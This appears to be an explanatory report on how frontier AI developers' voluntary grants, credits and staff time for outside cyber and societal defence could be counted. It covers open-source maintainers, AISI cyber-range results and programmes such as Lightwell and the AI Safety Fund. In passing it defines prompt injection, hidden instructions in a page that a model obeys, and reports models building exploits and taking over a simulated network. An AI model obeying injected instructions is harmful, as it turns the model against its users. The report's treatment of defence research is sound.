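# Voluntary funding by AI developers for cyber and societal defence

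## What outside defenders do and what AI developers give them

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have given money, free use of their models and staff time to outsiders who defend software, public services, elections and public health. The best known of these developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The work they support is outside defence, which means work by other organisations to protect people, and systems other than the developer's own products, from misuse of AI. For example, Microsoft supports outside defence when it helps a volunteer repair a free program that belongs to somebody else, but not when it repairs Windows, which it sells.

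### Who the defenders are

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and build on without paying, and almost every commercial program contains some. A maintainer, who is often unpaid, reviews the changes that others propose to such a program and releases its fixes. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a survey by the company Tidelift in which 60% of maintainers were unpaid and 61% of those worked alone. More than a third of the maintainers surveyed were therefore both unpaid and working alone.

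Even very widely used programs can have tiny teams. Curl, a tool for moving data across networks, has many billions of installations, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He and six other volunteers maintained it in 2025, when they received 181 reports of bugs and security flaws, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Open-source funding is very unevenly spread. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, compares the Linux Foundation's 2024 income of $292 million with the $2.4 million of the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorship.

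Water systems, electricity providers and local governments mostly run software that others wrote. They have long lacked the budget, staff and time to secure it, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, and many also need more workers who understand the physical equipment. The bills and taxes that fund them also have to pay for pipes, cables and roads. Hospitals and election offices face a similar constraint, since money spent on security can't go to wards or polling places. Biosecurity groups, which watch for outbreaks or try to stop people from getting what they need to make a dangerous pathogen, often have no paying customers and depend on grants.

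### From a flaw to an installed fix

wolfSSL is an open-source library that handles encryption in billions of devices. It supplies the main example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's scheme for giving selected defenders early use of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit, that is, a working attack. With it, an attacker could have forged the certificates that let a device tell a bank's real website from a copy. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

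Whoever finds a flaw like this one reports it privately to the maintainers and by convention keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a fix comes sooner, until about 45 days after the fix. Somebody then has to triage the report, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a security flaw or a harmless bug, and rating how serious it is. This takes judgement, and CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source projects, gives the example of a supposed flaw that works only for a user who already has full control of the machine, and so is not a security flaw. Once the maintainers accept the report, they write or review a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release a new version, usually with a public notice.

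At that point no device is safer yet, because wolfSSL is built into other products. Each manufacturer has to take the new version, rebuild its software and send out an update, which the owner then has to install. Zorz notes that when an application contains many open-source components, each needs its own patch and release, one after another.

AI has made the first of these steps, finding flaws, very easy. CNCF reports that many commercially available models can do it with simple prompts. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, and they show that fewer flaws reach the later steps.

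| Stage | Findings as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | no figure |

Each row is not simply a subset of the one before, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review and may include false alarms. Still, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight, partly because many reports are recent and patches take time. In June 2026, Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited 97 patches for 1,596 reports from the same dashboard, or 6%. By November the share had doubled, but the number of reported and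 unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. These are Anthropic's own counts, and VulnCheck, a security company that went through the records, found mismatches in them, as well as 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and maintainers describe the same problem. The team behind OpenSSL, another encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*) that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. In 2025 maintainers mostly complained about "slop", reports that a chatbot had made up. Since the spring of 2026 more of the reports have been real, which in some ways is worse, because maintainers can't throw them away. Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer,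 while the fix itself is usually quick. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. Quick fixes are consistent with a two-week average if most of that time is spent on waiting and assessment, though neither source breaks the time down.

Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming an engineer spends half an hour on each finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any repairs. The vendor has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but even at three minutes a finding, the labour would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

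AI already reduces the work in the later steps too, to some extent. Zorz reports that CodeMender, an AI agent from Google, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Businesses using a tool from Anthropic patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic says they were this fast because a business repairing its own code does not have to wait for a volunteer. That suggests the shortage is partly of people with the time and authority to approve fixes, which a better model does not supply. The shortage may ease as models get better at sorting real flaws from harmless bugs, though Stenberg finds they are still weak at this.

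### Why the same model helps attackers

Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in nearly the same way. Both read code for a mistake and then build an input that triggers it. Defenders need that input to prove the flaw is real. GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, now requires a working demonstration with every report on its own products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The same demonstration gives an attacker most of a working attack. The attacker then has far less left to do than defenders, who must still work through a queue of reports and persuade users to install the fix.

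A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic's security team used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. The delay between releasing a fix and installing it used to be tolerable, but it has therefore become one of the most dangerous stages in repairing a flaw.

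In the most recent measurement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told models to take over the most sensitive section of a simulated company network. AISI had built the network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in results from 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

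AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended, though still no passwords. The result is therefore poor evidence of whether an AI could break into a well-guarded bank, but better evidence of how fast the models are improving, since the older one made no progress on the same network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He told organisations to patch within hours.

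Developers try to keep defenders ahead of attackers by giving only vetted users access to their models' strongest cyber abilities. This head start is short because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the leading models by four to six months, by AISI's figures. Haigh expects them to match the Astra models during 2027. Help that reaches defenders after that may still be useful, but attackers will already have the same tools.

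### What developers give

The simplest gift is a cash grant, which the recipient can spend on wages. In a joint fund, several donors pool their money and a separate body chooses who gets it. Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, works this way, and Anthropic partnered with it in 2026 to help maintainers process bug reports.

Usage credits let recipients use a developer's models for free up to a set value, which the developer calculates at its own prices. With discounted access, recipients pay part of the bill. Some very large announcements, including OpenAI's $1 billion pledge for essential services, consist mainly of credits, discounted access, training and support.

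A developer can also give staff time. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a pilot for six open-source projects. They started with thousands of unchecked AI findings and passed on only 99 reports, all verified and sent privately, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The companies did the slow work of sorting the findings, so the projects' volunteers had far fewer to deal with.

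These forms of support are poor substitutes for one another. Credits mostly pay for work a model can do, so they help most with discovery, which already takes few resources, and somewhat with triage and drafting patches. Maintainers cannot pay themselves in credits, and a town with no security staff may be unable to use them until someone is trained to do so.

### Who pays for something that everyone can use

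The repaired version of wolfSSL is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A device maker that gave wolfSSL nothing gets the same fix as its largest sponsor, so users are tempted to let others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Zorz reports that most users of open source never pay. Not all outside defence is a public good. A training course has a limited number of seats, and if the students work for one water company, the benefit goes mostly to that company's customers.

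Frontier developers are also tempted to let others pay, since a fix that Google finances protects Anthropic's customers as well. They still have some reasons to give. Anthropic says the projects it scans underpin much of its own infrastructure, so it is partly protecting itself. But a company that weighs only its own benefit will spend much less than would be best for everyone together.

All the gifts described so far are voluntary contributions, meaning money, services or staff time that a developer gives for outside defence without a legal duty to do so. A required contribution is a payment for defence that a law or a regulator imposes on developers, such as a levy of a fixed share of revenue paid into a defence fund. A developer can reduce a voluntary contribution after a bad year or give it in whatever form suits the company, while a levy fixes the amount and lets a public body choose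 what to buy. Governments can also pay for defence themselves, which is public spending and neither kind of contribution. In July 2026, for example, the White House used existing federal resources to launch Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up their repair.

The announcements alone are not enough to judge whether voluntary giving is sufficient or could replace payments required by law. A million dollars in wages and a million dollars in credits buy different things, and a promise of either may take years to be fulfilled. The first step is to add up what developers have given, including a money value for the part that is not cash, and compare the total with an estimate of what defence needs. Deciding whether a law should compel payment then also requires checking whether the help so far has led to repairs and predicting how much companies will keep giving without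 one.

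## Deciding what counts as a contribution

Estimates of how much developers have given can vary enormously depending on what counts as a contribution. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the 50 largest American public companies and their foundations pledged $49.5 billion for racial justice. Washington Post journalists examined the pledges a year later and found that $45.2 billion consisted of loans or investments from which the companies could profit, more than half of it in mortgages, as quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *All Talk?*. Only $4.2 billion was grants, according to Baskin's *To advance racial justice, companies must reform their lending practices*.

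By then 37 companies had confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion, according to The Nation Thailand's *Corporate Americas $50 billion promise to confront racial justice*, a reprint of the Post's analysis. That was 3% of the total pledged, or 40% of the pledged grants if all of it was grants. Critics of the companies could cite the first percentage and defenders the second, which is a good reason to decide what counts before looking at the numbers.

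### What the gift is for

Only gifts for outside defence belong in the total. Research on the donor's own models does not count, even when the donor pays outsiders to do it. If OpenAI pays a university team to test whether OpenAI's newest model will help criminals, OpenAI is checking its own product. Better safeguards on a model leave outsiders less to defend against, but counting this work would let a developer enter most of its ordinary safety budget as a gift. Grants for general AI safety research are a borderline case because the results may help everyone. They have their own purpose code, so readers can include them or leave them out.

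Spending on the security of the donor's own products is also excluded. This rule is hard to apply because many gifts also benefit the donor, as when Anthropic scans open-source projects that it uses itself. A better test is whether outsiders get the result without paying for it, since excluding every self-interested gift would leave very little to count. Under this test, a patch to a free encryption library counts even if Anthropic uses the library, but a patch to Anthropic's own app does not.

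The total also excludes investments made for a return, whether the company buys shares in a security start-up, makes a loan or builds a service to sell. A good commercial service may protect more people than a small grant. If it does, that protection should lower the estimate of what defence still needs rather than raise the total of what companies gave. Free access to a product counts as a gift if the recipient owes nothing when it ends. The ledger should still show whether the free period leads into a paid contract, because free access is then partly marketing.

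### Whose money it is

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing as well as building models, and they have reasons unrelated to AI for supporting security work. Counting everything they give for outside defence therefore overstates what they give because of AI. Counting only what their AI divisions give would be worse, since a company can choose which division pays. The ledger lists each corporate group as one donor, so GitHub's staff time goes under Microsoft. It also marks any programme that began before 2023. A cloud company that only rents out other companies' models is not a frontier developer, so its gifts go on a separate list.

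A company's charitable arm, such as Google.org, also belongs to the group. Its gifts count when they go to somebody outside the group. A transfer from Google to Google.org doesn't count, because no defender has received anything yet, and counting both payments would count the same money twice.

A non-profit that owns shares in a developer, such as the OpenAI Foundation, is the hardest case to classify. Its wealth comes from the developer's success, which is a reason to count its grants. But the company gives up no revenue when the non-profit makes a grant, and the size of future grants depends on the share price. The ledger lists these grants in separate rows and gives the total with and without them. It excludes personal gifts by founders and employees because the company does not decide on them.

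### Promised or paid, and in what form

Suppose a developer announces a programme of "up to $10 million", awards $4 million to named recipients and has so far paid them $1 million. The ledger then has three rows:

- $1 million disbursed
- $3 million awarded but not yet paid
- $6 million announced as part of a ceiling

The rows add up to the headline total without overlapping, but only the $1 million has certainly reached a recipient. The company could stop at $4 million and still keep its commitment, because "up to" sets no minimum.

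There are arguments for using the amount announced, awarded or paid out as the main figure. 360Giving, a UK charity, runs a data standard for grants that requires funders to publish the amount awarded and makes other amounts optional. Under the UK government guidance *Publishing grant data*, government organisations should use this standard. An award names a recipient, so an outsider can check it, but the recipient may never use all of it, especially if it consists of usage credits. Payments are better evidence, but they come late, and counting only payments would make a new three-year programme look very small. Comparisons with what defence needs should therefore start from the amount paid out, as the minimum, and show awards and announcements separately.

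Cash, usage credits, discounts and staff time each have their own column, and the columns should not be added together without first adjusting the amounts. Otherwise, a donor who gave $1 million in cash and $9 million in credits would look as generous as one who gave $10 million for maintainers' wages. Credits are recorded at face value, which is the donor's list price, until someone works out what they are worth. A discount is the list price minus what the recipient paid, and it has its own column because the recipient still gets a bill. Staff time is recorded in hours because an hourly rate would be another guess.

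### Which year, and how to avoid counting twice

The ledger has to divide a multi-year pledge by year, because the cost of defence and the revenue of developers are usually annual figures. If a company pledges $30 million over three years from July 2026, the ledger records $5 million in 2026, $10 million in each of the next two years and $5 million in 2029. This assumes the company pays at an even rate, which may well be wrong, so the actual payment dates replace the estimate once they are known. Recording the full sum in the year of the announcement would make 2026 look very generous, and 2027 might look empty, even if defenders received the same amount in both years. That method would be simpler, though, and for a binding pledge it would reflect when the company took on the cost.

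Joint pledges are easy to count twice because each company can quote the whole sum in its own press release. Each donor's share therefore goes in its own row. If the donors haven't published their shares, the fund gets one row under all their names, because dividing it equally would mean making up a figure for each company.

Re-granting causes a similar problem. 360Giving points out that if a funder gives £1 million to a local body to redistribute, and both publish their grants, the area can appear to have received £2 million. The same would happen if Anthropic reported a grant to the Alpha-Omega fund, Alpha-Omega reported its grants to maintainers, and somebody added them up. 360Giving's *Guide to regranting* deals with this through the "For Regrant Type" field, which has seven codes for different arrangements and is filled in only by the original donor. The ledger similarly counts the money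 once, when it leaves the developer's group. A note gives the amount the fund has passed on, because maintainers receive nothing from a grant to Alpha-Omega until the fund pays them.

Companies also announce the same money more than once, often when they launch the next part of a programme. Before entering a sum, it's worth checking the donor's earlier announcements for the same figure.

### Recording what donors do not disclose

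Announcements often leave out how many years a pledge covers, how it divides between cash and credits, whether the money is new, and how much has been paid out so far. Companies do not always disclose these details when asked. The Post had data from 44 of the 50 companies, but seven of those refused to say how much they had spent.

The ledger should record an unpublished amount as "unknown", with the date of the last check. A zero would be false, and a spreadsheet counts an empty cell as zero in a total. If there is a ceiling or a confirmed minimum, the ledger should give that as a range. Totals will then read "at least $40 million, plus six gifts of unknown size". This will understate the giving of a company that gives generously but doesn't disclose the amount, though the company can correct that by publishing the figure.

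Each row of the ledger covers one gift, in one year, at one status. The blank ledger has these columns, listed downwards here to fit the page:

| Column | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Donor | Corporate group, and the subsidiary, charitable arm or linked non-profit that pays |
| Recipient | First organisation outside the group to receive the gift |
| Purpose | Outside defence, or general AI safety research |
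| Status | Announced, "up to", awarded or disbursed |
| Year | Calendar year, marked if the split is an estimate |
| Cash | Dollars |
| Usage credits | Dollars at face value |
| Discounts | List price minus price paid |
| Staff time | Hours |
| Overlaps | Joint donors, onward grants, earlier announcements |
| Evidence | Source, and date of last check |

### Project Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, Red Hat calls it "a $5 billion commitment" to help companies secure open-source software, with more than 20,000 engineers. But IBM and Red Hat also say they will sell the service through commercial subscriptions.

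Customers pay mainly for fixes that fit the software they already run. A bank may depend on a five-year-old version of a library and be unable to upgrade without breaking other programs. Lightwell's engineers adapt the fix to the old version (called backporting), and the bank's tools collect it from a Red Hat repository. IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), describes an annual subscription with two tiers. Lightwell Network supplies the fixes, and Clearinghouse Premier also lets members report flaws and request repairs for the versions they use.

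In May, IBM's head of software told Reuters that sales would begin within 30 days, according to Quartz (2026). IBM (2026) announced the commercial launch on 8 July, with Clearinghouse Premier open only to financial firms at first.

Outside observers mostly describe Lightwell as a business. Ashley (2026), in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source*, sees Red Hat applying its usual subscription model, built around Linux, to a much larger market. His firm works with technology vendors, so he has no obvious reason to play down a gift from one. Heather Meeker (2026), in *IBM's $5 Billion Bet on Open Source Security*, calls it an attempt to turn a public good into a commercial service. A Red Hat engineer told Infosecurity Magazine that the mission is to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers. Red Hat's *Friday Five* (2026) compares the commitment with IBM's $1 billion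 investment in Linux in 1999, and both do seem to be investments.

Some of the work does benefit people who don't pay. In October, IBM reported that Lightwell had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. The companies send applicable fixes back to the open-source projects, where anyone can use them once the maintainers accept them. Paying members get the fixes first, though, and *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, published in The Stack, reports that Red Hat's executives had no simple answer on how long everyone else will wait. The executives also expect premium-tier customers to help decide which packages Lightwell covers.

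The fixes that reach the public are a contribution in kind, but their cost is hard to separate from the cost of the product. If Red Hat writes a patch because a bank is paying for it, sharing the patch may take only a few extra hours of work. Only those extra hours are a contribution, because Red Hat has already sold the rest of the work to the bank.

IBM made a clearer gift in August 2026, when it offered Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-governmental organisations and think tanks in the United States. The gift's value depends on how many of them use it and what they would otherwise have paid.

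Even these gifts don't belong in the frontier developers' total. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, says in *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* (2026), an interview for the podcast Masters of Scale, that IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning that it does not compete to supply the large general models that other products build on. The gifts go on the separate list for other companies:

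| | Subscriptions | Free access for institutions | Fixes sent to open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Product for sale | Outside defence | Outside defence |
| Recipient | Paying companies | Universities, NGOs and think tanks | Maintainers, then all users |
| Status | On sale since July 2026 | Announced August 2026 | Under way |
| Value of the gift | None | Unknown | Unknown staff time |
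| Entry | Leave out | List for other companies | List for other companies |

The $5 billion can't go into either list, even as an upper limit for the gifts, because it also covers the commercial service and the companies did not say how much goes to each. They gave no period either, so it could mean $5 billion in one year or $500 million a year for ten. They also did not say whether they will hire new engineers or reassign existing ones. Divided among 20,000 people, $5 billion is $250,000 each, which might cover little more than a year of an American engineer's pay and overheads. If the sum includes existing employees' salaries, much of it may not be new spending. IBM repeated the figure in its July and August releases, so adding up the announcements would count the same money three times and give $15 billion.

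IBM could fill in most of the unknown entries by publishing how many institutions have signed up for free access, what they would have paid, and how many hours its engineers spend getting fixes accepted by projects that don't pay it.

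## Counting grants for cyber defence and AI safety research

Developers often publish the recipients of their grants without the sums, or a total without each donor's share. With these figures, grants should be the easiest gifts to count, because each one has a recipient and a fixed sum.

### OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI started this programme in June 2023 with $1 million for projects that use AI to defend computer systems. It offered grants in steps of $10,000, as credits, direct funding "and/or equivalents". It did not accept projects about methods of attack, and applicants had to intend their results to benefit the public.

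More than 600 had applied by the following June, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of the total, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). If the 28 projects shared the whole $1 million, the average grant was about $36,000, but neither update gives the size of any grant or the total paid.

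The 2024 update describes eight of the projects, which fall under different purpose codes in the ledger:

| Recipient | Work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coguard, a software company | Finding badly configured software | Outside defence |
| Boston University | Making language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code | Outside defence |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders by themselves | Outside defence |
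| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free tools for journalists, investigators and students | Outside defence |
| MIT | AI agents that carry out practice attacks | Borderline |
| David Wagner's laboratory, UC Berkeley | Defending language models against prompt injection | AI safety research |
| Adam Breuer's laboratory, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from recovering a model's private training data | AI safety research |
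| Mithril Security | Protecting the data that users send to an AI provider | AI safety research |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Wagner's group was working with OpenAI on defences. Anyone can use a published defence, but the companies that sell language models need it most, so his grant is counted as AI safety research. The MIT project could help defenders rehearse for an attack, or it could mainly measure what the models can do.

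Two of the eight had produced finished work by June 2024. Mithril had released open-source tools and a paper on their design, and Bernadett-Shapiro had created a workshop and a starter kit, with training aimed at people who investigate atrocities. OpenAI described the university projects as work in progress, which is normal for research after a year. Four of the eight are clearly outside defence, but OpenAI chose all eight to promote the programme, so they are a poor guide to the other 20.

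How much of the $1 million was cash matters a lot to the recipients, because under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) they may not sell credits, pass them on or exchange them for money. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* lets applicants request either a full research grant or only credits, so some of the 28 probably got cash.

Tax records don't settle the matter. American non-profits have to list their larger grants in a public return, and OpenAI's parent, now named the OpenAI Foundation, is a non-profit. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists no grant labelled as cybersecurity for 2023 or 2024, although the reporting threshold is $5,000 and the smallest cybersecurity grant is $10,000. The 2024 return does list $950,000 for UC Berkeley, labelled "Superalignment", OpenAI's word for research on controlling AI systems more capable than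 people. That money is easy to mistake for Wagner's grant.

The company most likely paid for the cybersecurity grants itself, since the programme's terms name the operating company and not the non-profit. The 2023 return also reports more than $15 million of support from OpenAI that year, but it combines grants and credits, so the cash share of the first $1 million is unknown.

### The move to credits

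In March 2025, OpenAI added "microgrants", which consist entirely of credits. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) promised $10 million in credits through the same grant programme and sought teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A notice reproduced in Grantable's grant directory entry, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, gives the new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense".

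This changed who the programme supports, from mostly people with a research idea to organisations that can put a lot of code through OpenAI's models. If OpenAI has kept to the two sums it announced, at least $10 million of the $11 million is credits and at most 9% is cash.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients. OpenAI did not say how much each would get or by when, so the ledger records $10 million as announced and the amounts awarded and used as unknown.

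Giving credits to a firm isn't a problem in itself, and experienced firms may well use them better than volunteers would. But the value to the public depends on what the firms do with them. If Semgrep repairs a free library, all its users benefit, but if it improves a product it sells, its customers benefit and the credits work more like a discount for a business partner.

The shortage of people to review findings is also a problem. Contrast Security's example of an AI scan cost $315. At that price, $10 million would pay for more than 30,000 scans of similar size, but it would not pay anyone to read the results. OpenAI's preference for teams that also fix flaws helps, provided those teams have enough paid staff of their own.

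OpenAI's later Daybreak programme, which widens access to its cyber models, is a separate gift and needs its own row.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than $10 million for research on AI safety and security. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as donors, alongside the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations, but doesn't include the amount each gave.

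The 2024 tax return lists a $1 million cash payment from OpenAI's non-profit to Meridian Prime, the fund's administrator, with "AI Safety Fund" as the purpose. That is about a tenth of the fund, and OpenAI may have given more through the company. The Forum's account gives no evidence that the other three companies each gave the same amount, which would bring the developers' total to $4 million. The ledger therefore has $1 million from OpenAI's non-profit and a joint row of more than $9 million for everybody else, which includes money that did not come from developers.

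In 2024, the fund made its first round of grants to researchers it had approached, for work on evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* did not list the recipients or the amounts, but it stated that the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. Most such models came from the companies that were paying for the fund.

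The ledger's rule on testing the donors' own models excludes this round from outside defence. There is a reasonable case for counting it, since the donors share the fund, so Google's money may pay for a test of Anthropic's model, and hospitals or banks can learn from published results what attackers will soon be able to do. That justifies listing the tests under their own heading, but the tests still don't help a hospital with its defences.

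The second round has better records. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. The Forum did not publish individual amounts. Dividing $5 million equally gives about $455,000 each, which allows a rough split by purpose:

| Purpose | Recipients | Amount if all grants are equal |
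|---|---|---|
| Outside defence | California Institute of Technology | $0.45 million |
| Borderline | Morgan State University | $0.45 million |
| Tests of AI models | Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Nemesys Insights, SecureBio, University of Illinois | $2.7 million |
| Other AI safety research | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto | $1.4 million |

The classification relies on project titles, so another reader might classify one or two projects differently. Caltech's project is the clearest case of outside defence, because it aims to detect biological threats made from proteins that imitate others. Morgan State is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, which could help a security team decide which tools to use but also measures the tools themselves. Nemesys Insights' project has a similar design, but its title includes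 the term "human uplift", which usually means how much a model helps people do something dangerous, in this case probably with the control systems of industrial plants.

On these assumptions, 9% to 18% of the round went to outside defence and a little over half to testing models. Unequal grants could change those percentages considerably, but outside defence would be the round's main purpose only if Caltech received a very large grant.

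The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The Forum, an association founded by the fund's four corporate donors, then took over. The change probably had little effect on which topics the second round covered, since the calls for proposals had gone out in late 2024. It matters more for the remaining money, which the Forum plans to spend on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. The Forum has given no amount or deadline for this spending. The two published totals leave roughly $5 million to cover the first round, administration and all future grants.

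### Credits for the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, and ARPA-H, its civilian counterpart for health, ran a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 to each of seven teams, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Together, the three companies gave $1.05 million in credits.

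The semifinal credits are harder to add up. DARPA (2025) refers to "the $5,000 in credits" that the three companies and Microsoft provided to each team, which could mean $5,000 from each company or $5,000 altogether. The contest had 42 teams at that stage, according to *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the challenge. If all 42 received credits, the semifinal credits were worth $210,000 on the lower reading and $840,000 on the higher one, bringing the total for the whole contest to between $1.26 million and $1.89 million. The developers also provided technical support, but DARPA does not report how many hours.

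Axios reported a much larger gift, of more than $1 million from each of the four companies. DARPA is the better source because it organised the contest and broke the amount down by team. The $1.05 million total for three companies may have been misreported as the amount each company gave.

The prizes were public money. Each of the seven finalists won $2 million in the semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), and the top three shared another $8.5 million in the final. DARPA put the contest's total prizes at more than $29 million, so the US government paid at least $15 in prizes for every dollar of credits from developers. The government later added $1.4 million for teams to fit their systems into real software. Saying that AI companies funded the challenge would be badly misleading, though their credits did save the teams money.

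Its results clearly count as outside defence. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those. The finalists agreed to make their systems open source, so other defenders can use them without paying.

It is less clear how much of the donated credit the teams used. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they spent $359,000 on computing in the final round, including $82,000 on language models. The $82,000 is only 8% of the $1.05 million donated for the final. Teams also needed credits to build their systems and for three practice rounds, so they probably used a good deal more in total. Still, language models cost fairly little in the round that produced the published results, and the prize money, which could pay engineers, was many times larger. The ledger records the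 credits as awarded and lists the amount used as unknown.

### Google.org's cybersecurity clinics

Google.org supports cybersecurity clinics at American universities, where supervised students give free security help to organisations that can't afford consultants, such as charities and small towns. The clinics clearly count as outside defence, although they deal with ordinary security problems as well as those that involve AI. They also address the shortage of people more directly than credits do, because somebody from the clinic can help a town clerk install updates.

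The ledger lists the clinics but has no amount for them yet, because Google's announced total needs checking against grant records. The omission is serious because a few million dollars in university grants could exceed all the cash in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Without this amount, the cash subtotal for outside defence and Google's share of it are both too low.

### OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project

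In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the gift as a grant and does not mention credits, so it is counted here as cash. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the fund supports work across a wide range of fields, including cryptography and game theory.

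The gift has several features that a sceptic of corporate giving would want. It is large, it has a named recipient, and OpenAI says it has no influence over project selection. The research also goes well beyond testing OpenAI's current products, and some of it is meant to remain useful even if today's alignment methods stop working.

Outside defence deals with misuse, where a person wants to do harm, whereas a misaligned system might do harm that nobody asked for. This distinction arguably matters little to a hospital, which has to keep intruders out whether or not a human sent them. Successful alignment research would make intrusions by misaligned systems less likely, but it wouldn't give the hospital a security team, so a grant for alignment research belongs with general AI safety research.

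The fund's headline total also needs care, because only part of it comes from AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute launched the fund with over £15 million in July 2025 and announced another £12 million in February 2026. OpenAI gave nearly half of the new money, or about a fifth of the full £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and public agencies from several countries among the other backers. It doesn't give Microsoft's or Anthropic's share, so both go in the ledger as unknown.

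OpenAI's non-profit has paid for similar research directly. Its 2024 return lists 14 superalignment grants worth $4.93 million, an average of about $352,000. That is roughly ten times the average cybersecurity grant, if those 28 projects shared $1 million. The non-profit also gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, in both 2023 and 2024. These payments total $5.6 million, all in cash.

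### The subtotal

The AI Safety Fund has its own row in the table below because its donors pooled their money for several purposes. All credits are at face value.

| Gift | Cash | Credits | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, 2023 fund | | | $1 million, split between cash and credits |
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, 2026 | | $10 million | Amount used |
| AI Cyber Challenge | | $1.26–1.89 million | Amount used, staff hours |
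| Google.org clinics | | | Amount to be confirmed |
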